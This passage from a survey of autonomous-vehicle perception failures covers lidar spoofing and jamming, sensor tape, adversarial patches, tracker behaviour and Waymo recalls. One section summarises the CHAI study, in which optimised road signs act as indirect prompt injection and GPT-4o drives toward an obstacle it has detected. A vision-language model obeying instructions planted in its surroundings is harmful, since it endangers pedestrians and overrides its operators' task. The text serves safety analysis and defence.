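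*MOBA* (2025) divides attacks on lidar signals into injection, which adds points for an object that isn't there, and removal, which makes a real object disappear. Injection with a laser requires precise synchronisation and a clear line of sight to the sensor. Many newer sensors make injection harder by varying when they fire. If the firing time varies at random by up to a microsecond and the attacker can't predict it, the false points scatter over 150 metres instead of forming the shape of a car. Some sensors also give their pulses a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint, and reject pulses that lack it.

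*Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* (Bell, UCI News, 2024) describes tests of first-generation and newer lidars by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University. The researchers injected a false pedestrian and the front of a false car into the data of first-generation lidars. Team member Sato says in the article that injecting chosen shapes works only on the first generation, because newer lidars use random timing and fingerprints. The team found another way to disrupt the newer sensors. An injection result from an old lidar is therefore weak evidence about a current one, but a sensor that resists injection may still be vulnerable to attacks that hide real objects.

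One of the most effective removal methods needs no synchronisation with the lidar. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attacker who fires pulses far more often than the lidar does. Nearly every measurement then contains several false returns that overwhelm the real one, and the point cloud becomes close to random noise. Software that receives only the finished points has almost nothing from which to recover the scene. The paper therefore works with the full waveform, the receiver's record of light over time, which retains more information than the list of points.

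An adaptive version of the attack fires only while the lidar scans the target. A car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away covers about five degrees of the lidar's view, and a sensor that turns ten times a second scans those five degrees in 1.4 milliseconds. The rest of the point cloud stays normal, so the attack is harder to notice than full jamming.

*ATLAS* (2026), a large benchmark of simulated attacks, tests removing points over sectors of different widths and injecting 100 to 1,000 points. Early attack devices could inject about as many points as the low end of that range, while a newer one can inject up to 4,200 in any shape. A lidar that measures every 0.2 degrees horizontally and vertically receives roughly 550 points from the back of a car 20 metres away, and about 140 at 40 metres. Current equipment can therefore inject enough points to imitate a car convincingly, if it can get past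 the sensor's timing defences.

*ATLAS* also separates the early effects of an attack from the later ones. When an attack begins, a detector that combines several frames still has clean frames in memory, which may help it resist the first false points. If the attack continues, those points enter the memory and can support the next false detection. Combining frames therefore protects better against a brief attack than a sustained one. The benchmark adds its attacks in software, so it measures how detectors respond to corrupted points, not how well someone at the roadside could keep a laser on a moving sensor.

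Lidar attacks can also make a car misjudge its position. Many systems estimate their movement by aligning each scan with earlier ones, and false points can distort that alignment. Buildings and other distinctive surroundings used to make this difficult, because they supply many real points that conflict with the false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame much of this resistance in real urban and indoor settings by changing the injected shapes over time to suit how the software aligns scans. They also tested a defence that compares the estimated movement with readings from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. An outside laser can't alter those readings, and the comparison detected the attacks accurately.

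Some attacks need no laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) uses mirrors, which are cheap and passive. Suppose a pulse travels 10 metres to a tilted mirror, then 5 metres sideways to a wall, and returns the same way. Because the lidar's calculation treats the path as straight, it records a point 15 metres ahead, where there may be only empty road. It records nothing at the mirror. Dark materials also remove points, as black paint does. In *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), a black cloth that absorbs more than 95% of near-infrared light left almost no points where it covered an object. This attack again targeted the car's estimate of its own position, which depends on recognising fixed landmarks.

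Detectors can also learn to use an object's lidar shadow, the gap in the points behind the object, as evidence that it is there. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues attack detectors through such shadows at distances of 1 to 14 metres. They report that their own defence stopped the attack every time.

*MOBA* describes an attack on the developer's training data. The attacker alters a small part of that data so that the detector learns to fail whenever a certain material is present. The attacker doesn't need equipment to fire pulses at the car, but does need a way to get the altered examples into the training set.

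### Tape and scratches on the sensor

An attacker who can touch a parked car can alter what a sensor receives wherever the car goes. *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, a paper from a group in Munich, covers both lidar and cameras. The attacker has to stick a specific tape over the sensor (Laskov, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, 2026). The group presented the paper in August 2026 at VehicleSec, a vehicle-security symposium (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026).

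If a transparent film over a camera bends incoming light sideways by two degrees, an object 10 metres away appears 0.35 metres from its true position, and one 50 metres away appears 1.75 metres off, about half the width of a lane. The detector could still recognise the object with high confidence and draw a box that fits it in the image, because the error occurs before the image reaches the detector. Tape that shifts a lidar's view could likewise move its points without deleting any.

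This attack is hard to use on many cars because it requires contact with each one. But the attacker doesn't have to aim at a moving vehicle, and the tape keeps working until someone removes it. Laskov presents the attack as a possible future danger and describes no case on public roads. If the tape affects only one sensor, a comparison with the others should reveal a constant offset. If a camera and a lidar both shift by the same amount, they could give the same wrong position.

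Scratches on a camera lens could have a similar effect without tape. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies how they change the depth that a model estimates. Ordinary wear also scratches lenses, so this is another trigger that could arise by accident, although a deliberate scratch may be worse than a typical one.

### When sensor fusion helps and when it doesn't

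Fusion helps when false data from one sensor contradicts data from another. If an attacker injects lidar points that mimic a car on an empty road, the camera shows no car and the software can reject the points. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) confirmed that fusion resists crude attacks like this.

The same study found that an attacker can get around this protection by changing the apparent distance of a real car instead of inventing one. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points in front of or behind the car don't contradict the camera if they fall inside the car's box in the image. Duke University's *WARNING* says that just a few such points can cause the system to make a dangerous decision.

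A size check could catch some of these attacks, and it would reject large displacements more easily than small ones. In the example camera, a car 1.8 metres wide at 40 metres spans 75 pixels. If false points put it at 20 metres, the same box implies a width of 0.9 metres, which is implausible for a car. If they put it at 36 metres, the implied width is 1.6 metres, which is common for small cars.

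A single object can also mislead a camera and a lidar together, because its shape affects both the shading in an image and the positions of the lidar points. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used this to challenge the assumption that no one can attack every sensor at once. A later paper extends the idea to radar. According to its abstract, quoted in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*, two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from a test car that used all three sensors.

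*SoK* (2026), a review of perception attacks, includes a simulated attack that combines infrared light aimed at the camera with false lidar points. It concludes that attackers can exploit the redundancy that developers add for safety, because agreement between sensors makes a false object more credible. The simulation supports that reasoning but leaves out how hard it is to align both attacks on a moving car. Sensor fusion still makes attacks harder, even when it can't prevent them.

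### Words on a sign as instructions

A vision-language model can misread a scene in a way that an ordinary detector can't. It converts the camera images into lists of numbers, converts the developer's text into lists of the same kind, and passes both to a language model:

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here I is the image, p is the developer's text prompt, f_v and f_t convert them, and f_l writes the answer y. The prompt might ask what the car should do next. If the image contains a sign that reads "turn left", those words also influence the answer. This design has no reliable way to distinguish the developer's instructions from words in the street. An attack that exploits this is called indirect prompt injection.

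Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that take control of a model in this way. Their attacker could query the model and knew its prompt, but not its internals. The search had two stages:

1. A language model proposed short commands. The program placed each one in the test images, recorded whether the target model obeyed, and returned the result so that the next proposal could improve. This produced a list of up to ten phrases.
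2. An optimiser tried combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It kept the best, concentrated its next guesses around them, and repeated the process.

The goal was one sign that would work in as many images as possible.

The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that takes six camera images, asks a series of questions about the scene and chooses an action. The researchers ran it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open InternVL2.5 8B, on real street images from a public dataset. In a typical scene, pedestrians were crossing ahead and the correct action was to brake. The attack succeeded if the model instead chose the action written on the sign.

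With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of trials on the images used to design the signs. The table shows the results on new images and from a test on a small robotic vehicle.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

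The result for GPT-4o is clear, and it also held on images the optimiser had not used. The DriveLM result for InternVL is much weaker, because that model chose the attacker's action a third of the time even when no sign was present. The sign raised that rate by 18 percentage points, and each rate has a reported spread of about 15 points.

The sign's colours mattered as well as its wording. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes a scene in which GPT-4o ignored a sign that said "Proceed" in black on neon green, but obeyed the same word in yellow on a darker green. Across all tests of signs telling the car to proceed, phrases from the list succeeded 66% of the time in plain colours such as black and white. Randomly chosen phrases in optimised colours succeeded 58% of the time, and optimising both the phrase and the colours raised the success rate to 84%.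 Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in published examples, so some bystanders might not understand the instruction.

In the small-vehicle test, a second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed the signs and photographed the scene with the vehicle's camera under different lighting and from different positions. One of GPT-4o's answers identified the robot and the risk of a collision, but still gave the command to move forward because a sign saying "PROCEED ONWARD" suggested that it was safe. The model had detected the obstacle, so a better detector would not have prevented this error.

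The percentages measure commands, not collisions. The runs without an attack didn't include a blank sign, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the words from the effect of adding an object. However, GPT-4o ignored some signs, which suggests that an object alone isn't enough. In a separate drone-landing test on another model, LLaVA, a conventional patch covering 5.5% of the image was also much less effective, raising the success rate only from 0% to 10%.

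A developer can't make a car ignore all text, because the car must understand temporary signs and people who direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the current situation. This check would reject a sign directing the car into a crossing full of people, but it might accept a false detour sign.

The tested models are not the ones used in production cars. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, and the researchers didn't train them for driving or to resist such attacks. A source at a self-driving company told Ismail that, as of February 2026, no production car relied solely on a vision-language model for its behaviour. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, said the attack would matter only to a car that did, and that its own system uses several models and separate safety limits. This is a reasonable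 argument for a lower risk, but it is a supplier's argument, not the result of testing its cars with these signs. *CHAI* also doesn't show how a vision-language-action model would behave, since such a model outputs a path or steering commands and may never write down the decision that the signs were designed to change.

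## How a wrong detection becomes a wrong manoeuvre

In one answer from the sign experiments, GPT-4o identified the robot blocking the way but still gave the command to drive on. A car can also drive correctly even when its detector misses an object for a frame or two. Whether a misdetection changes the car's behaviour depends on the steps between the detector and the wheels, which remove some errors and pass others on.

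### How a tracker confirms and drops an object

A tracker does not pass every detection straight to the planner. For each new frame, it typically goes through four steps:

1. It predicts where each known object should be, from the object's last position and velocity.
2. It matches the new detections to these predictions.
3. It corrects each matched prediction.
4. It starts a tentative track for each unmatched detection and counts a miss for each unmatched track.

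The correction in step 3 is

estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

where K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the prediction is less certain. If the tracker predicts a car at 30 metres, the detector places it at 31 metres and K is 0.2, the new estimate is 30.2 metres. A single bad measurement therefore moves the object only a little. During a gap in detections the tracker continues with predictions alone, which become less certain with every frame.

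The planner treats an object as present from when the tracker confirms it until the tracker deletes it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule in which the tracker confirms an object after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. The paper takes H = 4 and R = 6 from Baidu's Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 from Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. A tracker from the research literature uses H = 4 and R = 40. At ten frames a second, 40 frames last four seconds, which is long enough to bridge most gaps in detection, but the car may also keep braking for an object that has gone. Some production cars remember traffic signs for much longer.

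### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose the average miss rate is still 10%, but a trigger present in 5% of encounters causes a miss rate of 98%, while the rate in all other encounters is 5.4%.

| Encounters | Share | Misses per frame | Chance of ten misses in a row |
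|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 5% | 98% | 82% |
| No trigger | 95% | 5.4% | 2 in 10 trillion |
| All | 100% | 10% | 4.1% |

The detector with correlated misses is about 400 million times more likely to miss ten frames in a row than the one with independent misses, but both score the same on a test that counts missed frames. At ten frames a second, ten missed frames last one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

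With Apollo's settings, the tracker confirms an object only after four detections in a row, so the triggered object would hardly ever reach the planner. At a 98% miss rate, four in a row happens about once in six million attempts. The rule also filters out independent false detections, which at a rate of 1% of frames would produce four in a row once in a hundred million attempts. But it lets persistent ones through. The moon looks like a yellow light in one frame after another, so the tracker soon confirms it.

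### How fusion settles a disagreement

When two sensors report the same object in slightly different places, the software usually weights each measurement by its expected accuracy. If a camera puts a car at 44 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and lidar puts it at 40 metres with a typical error of 0.2 metres, the weighted result is 40.01 metres. This works as long as the expected errors are right. If a mirror or an attacker's laser shifts the lidar reading by 10 metres, the software may still treat it as accurate to 0.2 metres and give the camera almost no weight.

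Sensor disagreement is harder to resolve when one sensor reports an object and the other reports nothing. Suppose each sensor independently misses a real object in 10% of frames and reports a false one in 1%.

| Rule | Real object missed | False object reported |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if either sensor reports it | 1% | 2% |
| Accept only if both report it | 19% | 0.01% |

The emergency braking system in the Williston crash used the second rule. Many systems weigh the evidence instead, but they have the same trade-off between missing real objects and detecting false ones.

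The first rule protects well against a trigger that affects only one sensor. In the ten-frame example, if the lidar misses 10% of frames at random, ten joint misses are practically impossible. If the trigger affects both sensors, as a black car at night might, and each then misses 98% of frames, the chance of ten joint misses is 3.3%, only slightly below the 4.1% for one sensor. Fusion also doesn't automatically preserve each sensor's strengths. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran Apollo's perception software on recorded drives. The combined sensors detected more than lidar alone beyond 30 metres, but made only partial use of what the camera detected farther away.

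### Perception errors in the Apollo driving software

To find out which errors matter for driving, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed the perception system in Apollo 3.5. They replaced it with a perception error model, a program that takes the true objects from a simulator and adds errors before the planner receives them:

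R = DP(W + E)

Here W is the true set of objects, E the added error, DP the software that decides how to drive, and R the car's response. Because the researchers choose E, they can change one kind of error without changing the rest of the system. They ran each combination at least 30 times.

In one group of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the model removed that vehicle from the car's detections for varying periods. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short.

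The model produces such gaps with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous frame was also a miss. With a 10% miss rate, ten frames a second and gaps that last one second on average, a missed frame is followed by another miss 90% of the time. The chance that ten given consecutive frames are all misses is 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9%, almost the same as in the trigger example.

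In the test with a pedestrian stepping into the road, the model's detections were correct in every frame, but with some probability the software lost the track and treated the next detection as a new object. As that probability approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity, so it did not predict a crossing path and did not brake. The Tempe crash involved the same weakness. Frequent short interruptions did less harm when the car was following another vehicle, because a vehicle already in the lane is an obstacle even without a predicted path.

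In another test, a pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road. Apollo failed whether the position errors were large, small or absent, so the fault was in the planner and a better detector would not have fixed it.

The 2020 error models were made by hand. For the 2023 study, the researchers ran Apollo's own perception software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. They compared its output with the human-checked labels, grouping objects by their distance and direction from the car and by how much of each was visible. For each group, they modelled how detections start and stop and how far off the reported positions are. They then added these errors to simulated drives with Apollo 5.0, running each setup 500 times. *PEM* treats a gap of less than one metre between the car and the obstacle as seriously as a collision.

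| Test | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% under 1 m | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera-only version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other versions. It failed because it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so Apollo did not foresee the collision. It was safer in the combined test than in the pedestrian test, apparently because Apollo drove more slowly behind the other vehicle. These figures are for Apollo's camera software with one front camera, so they are little evidence of how a car designed to drive on cameras alone would perform.

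The 2020 study found that position errors made little difference to the outcome for a crossing pedestrian, even when they were typically 12% of the distance. This is possibly because the errors were random from frame to frame, so a tracker could average them out. Averaging over ten frames reduces a random 12% error to about 4%. The learned models also include a constant offset for each zone, which averaging does not remove.

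Learned error models can underestimate long runs of misses if they leave out the trigger. The 2023 model, for example, accounts for an object's position and visibility, but not its colour, posture or clothing. Such a model, fitted to the encounters in the ten-frame example without a record of the trigger, would give a 51% chance that a miss follows a miss, and a 0.02% chance of ten misses in a row instead of 4.1%. A simulated car could pass its tests only because these long runs were too rare. The 2023 model also adds errors only to objects that exist, so it can't be used to test whether a car brakes for objects that aren't there.

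### Whether a hidden stop sign makes a car run it

Wang and colleagues asked the same question about adversarial patches. They printed five stop signs with published attacks, filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed the sign in each distance range. In a simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. The rest of the simulated driving system was a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The researchers ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

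The attacks hid the sign in up to 71% of frames, yet the simulated car never crossed the stop line. It had confirmed the sign before it reached the last point where it could stop, and the patches caused too few missed detections there to delete the sign's track. At 30 mph that point is about 15 metres away, and under one of the attacks the detector YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

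The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average share of frames over the whole distance in which YOLOv2 failed to detect the altered sign, but YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. It missed the unaltered sign in 66% of frames, averaged in the same way.

The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks for the complete system. They concentrated on the distances between where the detector first finds the sign and where it is too late to brake. They also gave more weight to small images of the sign. At constant speed, a car spends as many frames going from 40 metres to 20 as from 20 metres to the sign, although the sign's image only doubles in size over the first 20 metres.

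| Attack and detector | Frames hidden at critical distances, original | Redesigned | Runs past the stop line, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 33% | 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 34% | 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 27% | 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

The braking rate also affected whether the car stopped. At 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with the original FTE patch when it braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². Hard braking takes 20 metres instead of 36, so the car could still respond to detections between 20 and 25 metres from the sign, where the original patch hid it in only 12% of frames. With the redesigned patch, the car ran the sign every time at either braking rate. When a pedestrian wore a patch on a T-shirt, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs with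 the original pattern and 82% with the new one, averaged over three detectors and three speeds.

Like the estimates for cars that remember signs, the experiment assumes independent misses, so it probably underestimates some attacks. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. Still, the results show that a high miss rate is not enough by itself to make a car break a traffic rule, and the redesigned patches show that tracking does not make such attacks harmless.

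### Driving models without an object list

An end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects, so engineers can't add errors to one or count the frames in which a pedestrian is missing from it. They can instead run the model on a scene, edit the pedestrian out of the images, run it again and compare the planned paths. If the path stays the same, the pedestrian did not affect the decision. But the comparison can't show whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them but gave them too little weight.

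Outcome scores need the same care as detection rates. In *Off the Rails*, patches that succeeded on one recording lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3% across all recordings. A fall of that size could come from slightly worse driving everywhere or from a total failure in one scene out of thirty. Recorded scenes also can't fully show whether the model would have recovered from its mistake, because the images normally follow the path the original car took. *Beyond Crash* avoided this limit by letting the attacked car drive, so it could measure the route the car took.

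Some newer designs keep an intermediate output that can be inspected, such as Waymo's object list. A language model's answers about the scene, like GPT-4o's description of the robot, are weaker evidence than an object list that the planner uses, because a model can describe a hazard without the description influencing its choice.

### A car that slowed and drove into the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. The water swept it away, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* says it entered the water at roughly 40 mph, but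 this seems to confuse the speed limit with the car's speed.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. A missed detection can't explain this case, because the car slowed for the water. Slowing down makes sense for many uncertain hazards, since it makes hitting a pothole or debris less severe, but it does little against water deep enough to float a car.

Perception may still have contributed. The software needed an estimate of the water's depth, and a camera or lidar mostly measures its surface. Waymo didn't say in its filing whether the software underestimated the depth or allowed too much risk. A single reported event also isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it provides over half a million trips a week, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those trips involved a flooded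 road.

The car had already detected the water, so training the detector on more pictures of flooded roads would make it more confident, but the car could still drive in. Waymo's interim remedy kept its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. That changes neither the detector nor the planner, and in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report describing a final remedy. A Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

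Making the cars more cautious can also disrupt traffic and service. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane at water that, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. On 18 November, Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one of these cars as disabled, so at least one stop may not have been a decision to stay out of the water.

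Engineers can separate the possible causes by replaying the recorded scene with the true depth of the water in place of the software's estimate. If the car now stops, they need to improve the estimate, but if it still drives in, they need to change the planner's rule. They can use the same method for a missed pedestrian, correcting the detections first, then the tracks, then the predicted paths, to see which correction changes the manoeuvre. More than one part may need repair, as Waymo's account of its cars in construction zones suggests.

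Waymo's recall of cars that drove on too early at school buses shows how hard it is to judge a repair from outside. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents came after it. The repair may have missed the cause, but a growing fleet or closer reporting could also have raised the number of recorded incidents. Waymo's records of the later incidents could help settle this if they show whether the software still registered the bus's flashing lights and stop arm when each car moved off.

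## Finding triggers by analysis and in recorded driving data

Replaying a recording can explain an incident that has already happened. To find triggers before an incident, engineers can analyze the design of the sensors and software for what might go wrong, or search recorded drives for recurring errors. Analysis can begin before the car has driven at all, but it finds only triggers that someone thinks of. Searching recordings can also reveal unexpected ones, as long as a car has encountered them.

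### How engineers list possible triggers

Under ISO 21448, engineers start from hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for an obstacle. They list the functional insufficiencies that could lead to it and the conditions that could trigger each one. The standard has separate headings for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for foreseeable misuse. Engineers then estimate whether the system would respond acceptably to each trigger.

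*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) reviews three methods that the standard suggests for this. Cause tree analysis starts with a hazardous event and traces its possible causes. Failure mode and effects analysis traces the consequences of one component's failure. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe commands and their causes. In one example, a highway pilot gives no brake command before a collision because it has wrongly calculated that the road is clear. A blocked sensor or a delayed message could be the trigger.

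All three methods depend on what the experts already know, and each has its own limitation. A cause tree usually treats causes as independent events that either happen or don't, but rain and a wet road occur together, and brightness varies continuously. The second method considers one failure at a time, so it could overlook a miss that happens only when a car is both far away and against a blue background. The third doesn't represent chance, although the same glare may cause a miss on one day and not on the next.

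Xing and colleagues tried to make the list more systematic with two ontologies, which are structured catalogues of concepts, their properties and the relationships between them. One covers sources of triggers, which are things the car must respond to (such as pedestrians), things it should ignore (such as leaves), and conditions such as rain and light. The other covers the stages of perception, from sending out a laser pulse to classifying and tracking an object. For each combination of a source's property and a stage, engineers assume the worst plausible case and note the effect.

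Applied to a dark obstacle and a lidar, the method works like this:

1. The source is a movable obstacle, and the property is its surface material.
2. The stage is signal reflection. In the worst case, the material reflects almost no laser light.
3. The effect is a severe loss of signal strength and a slight loss in the number of returns.
4. The resulting potential trigger is a carton of low-reflectance material on the road.
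5. The engineers grade it from 1 to 4 for how likely the worst case is and from 1 to 4 for how serious the perception failure would be.

Xing and colleagues derived 87 potential triggers from seven sources and tested 20 of them on their sweeping vehicle. Fifteen changed the vehicle's behaviour. The analysis was right that a dark carton reflects weakly, but the carton didn't change the vehicle's behaviour in this test, possibly because the slow sweeper came close enough to detect the reflection anyway.

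Some other results would have been hard to predict from the sensors alone. The sweeper used its camera to recognise pedestrians and its lidar to find obstacles, without combining the two. When the camera failed to recognise a squatting person, the lidar still detected an obstacle, so the vehicle steered around the person instead of stopping to wait. That would be dangerous if the person stood up and walked. The two most serious cases involved water droplets on the lidar and a thin rod sticking out over the road. According to the paper's text, the vehicle hit its target in both cases, but the results table lists them as near collisions that a safety driver prevented.

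### What the lists miss

The ontology method includes some combinations, such as a pedestrian behind a traffic barrel, but it can't cover them all. The 87 triggers alone form 3,741 pairs and 105,995 groups of three. Xing and colleagues also consider it impractical to analyse a recognition algorithm theoretically, so they reason from general features such as colour and shape. An engineer using this method might list "unusual colour" as a trigger, but would have no reason to list a pink coupe of a particular size, seen from a particular angle in a stormy city.

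The standard doesn't fill this gap. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, note that its list of scenario factors isn't exhaustive and that it provides no concrete method for finding new triggers. It also gives little numerical guidance on which triggers matter most, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*. They estimate the risk from each insufficiency as a product:

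risk = p(insufficiency) × p(dangerous scene) × p(no control) × p(harm)

Each probability after the first assumes that the previous event has happened. Suppose a detector misses a certain kind of vehicle once in 100 hours of driving. One miss in 1,000 happens where it is dangerous, half of those dangerous misses lead to a collision that nobody can avoid, and a fifth of the collisions cause serious harm. The risk is then one case of serious harm per million hours. Yu and colleagues cite a limit of 0.68 cases per million hours for the whole vehicle, derived from US accident rates, so this insufficiency alone could exceed the limit.

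The calculation depends on knowing how often the insufficiency occurs, and analysis alone can't supply that number.

### Checking an expert's list against recordings

Adee used recorded data to look for causes that experts had left out when explaining why a lidar system might miss a vehicle. The experts first drew a network of expected causes, such as weather, reflections and other objects blocking the view, with probabilities taken from the data. A program then picked out scenes that would be very improbable if the network were complete, and the experts looked through them for a missing cause.

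For missed vehicles, the experts could suggest an explanation for just over half of these scenes and attributed 29 to chance. Their explanations included dense traffic, the vehicle's dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer. In eight cases they suspected an error in the human label, so the detector may have been right.

Adee then added three of the suggested causes to the network, one at a time, and counted the improbable scenes again. If a suggestion is correct, the network should explain more of the data and the count should fall.

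| Suggested cause | Change in improbable scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Highway or city driving | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for highway or city driving is inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from cities. Even the result for traffic density doesn't prove that density causes misses, because, as Adee notes, a third factor absent from the network could lie between the two.

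Including traffic density also changed the estimated effect of a blocked view, because dense traffic both hides vehicles and makes misses more likely for other reasons. In one zone around the car, the lidar system missed 79% of largely hidden vehicles, but the estimate rose to 95% after Adee adjusted for traffic density. A developer who compared only the unadjusted figure with an 80% limit would have wrongly concluded that the system was within it.

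### Finding errors without human labels

This kind of search needs labels, and a fleet records far more images than people can label. Without labels, a program can compare outputs that should agree. If lidar returns a car-shaped group of points where the camera detector reports nothing, at least one of them is probably wrong. If four detectors mark a pedestrian and a fifth doesn't, the fifth may be wrong. If a detector reports a car in one frame, doesn't report it in the next and then reports it again, it probably missed the car in between.

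*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this kind, which looks for cars that a camera detector missed. A tracker follows each detected car into the next frame, and the system records a possible miss if no detection there overlaps the tracked box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The system also shifts detections from one camera of a stereo pair to where they should appear in the other camera's image and looks for a match.

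Many possible misses are false alarms, for example when the tracker has drifted off the car. A second model therefore estimates whether each one is real from about a dozen numbers, such as the box's position, size and overlap with other boxes. The researchers trained the detectors, tracker and second model on scenes from a video game, then tested the system on KITTI, a public collection of real drives. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if the system ranks every real miss above every false alarm.

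| Detector | Frames, all possible misses | Frames, with second model | Stereo, all possible misses | Stereo, with second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The two comparisons found mostly different errors. For RRC, the most accurate detector, the system predicted 1,335 misses from successive frames and 1,509 from stereo pairs, but only 493 were in both groups.

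Ramanagopal and colleagues also mapped predicted misses from recorded drives through Oxford. Several junctions had about twice as many predicted misses per frame as others that looked similar. A developer could use such a map to decide where to test next. But the map shows misses per frame, not per car, so a junction with twice as many cars in view would also stand out, even if the detector missed the same share of them. The Oxford images had no labels to check this against.

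The 0.94 in the table measures how well the system sorts the possible misses it has collected, not what share of all misses it finds. If the detector never detects an object, neither comparison flags a possible miss. This is a serious weakness in a search for triggers, because systematic errors are consistent. Suppose a trigger makes a detector miss a car in 98% of frames, and the car is in view for 50 frames. If misses are independent, the detector misses the car in all 50 frames in 36% of encounters, and the system finds none of those misses.

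Comparing different sensors can help here, because lidar may detect the car throughout. Comparing different models helps only if they don't make the same error. In the SCROD experiments, four of the five detectors sometimes classified the same yellow sports car as a motorcycle.

### From single errors to a subgroup

Subgroup discovery, also known as slice discovery, searches a perception system's errors for shared features, which an engineer can't see from a list of, say, 10,000 missed cars. Older tools search through tags such as "rain" or "night", but someone has to supply the tags, and the tools can't find patterns that the tags don't describe.

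Newer methods usually start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from an image, so that similar images get similar numbers. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, apply the idea to object detectors in four steps:

1. **Embed.** The program cuts out each correct detection, missed object and false detection, and also a region twice as large around it. A vision-language model turns both crops into numbers, so the embedding reflects the object and its surroundings.
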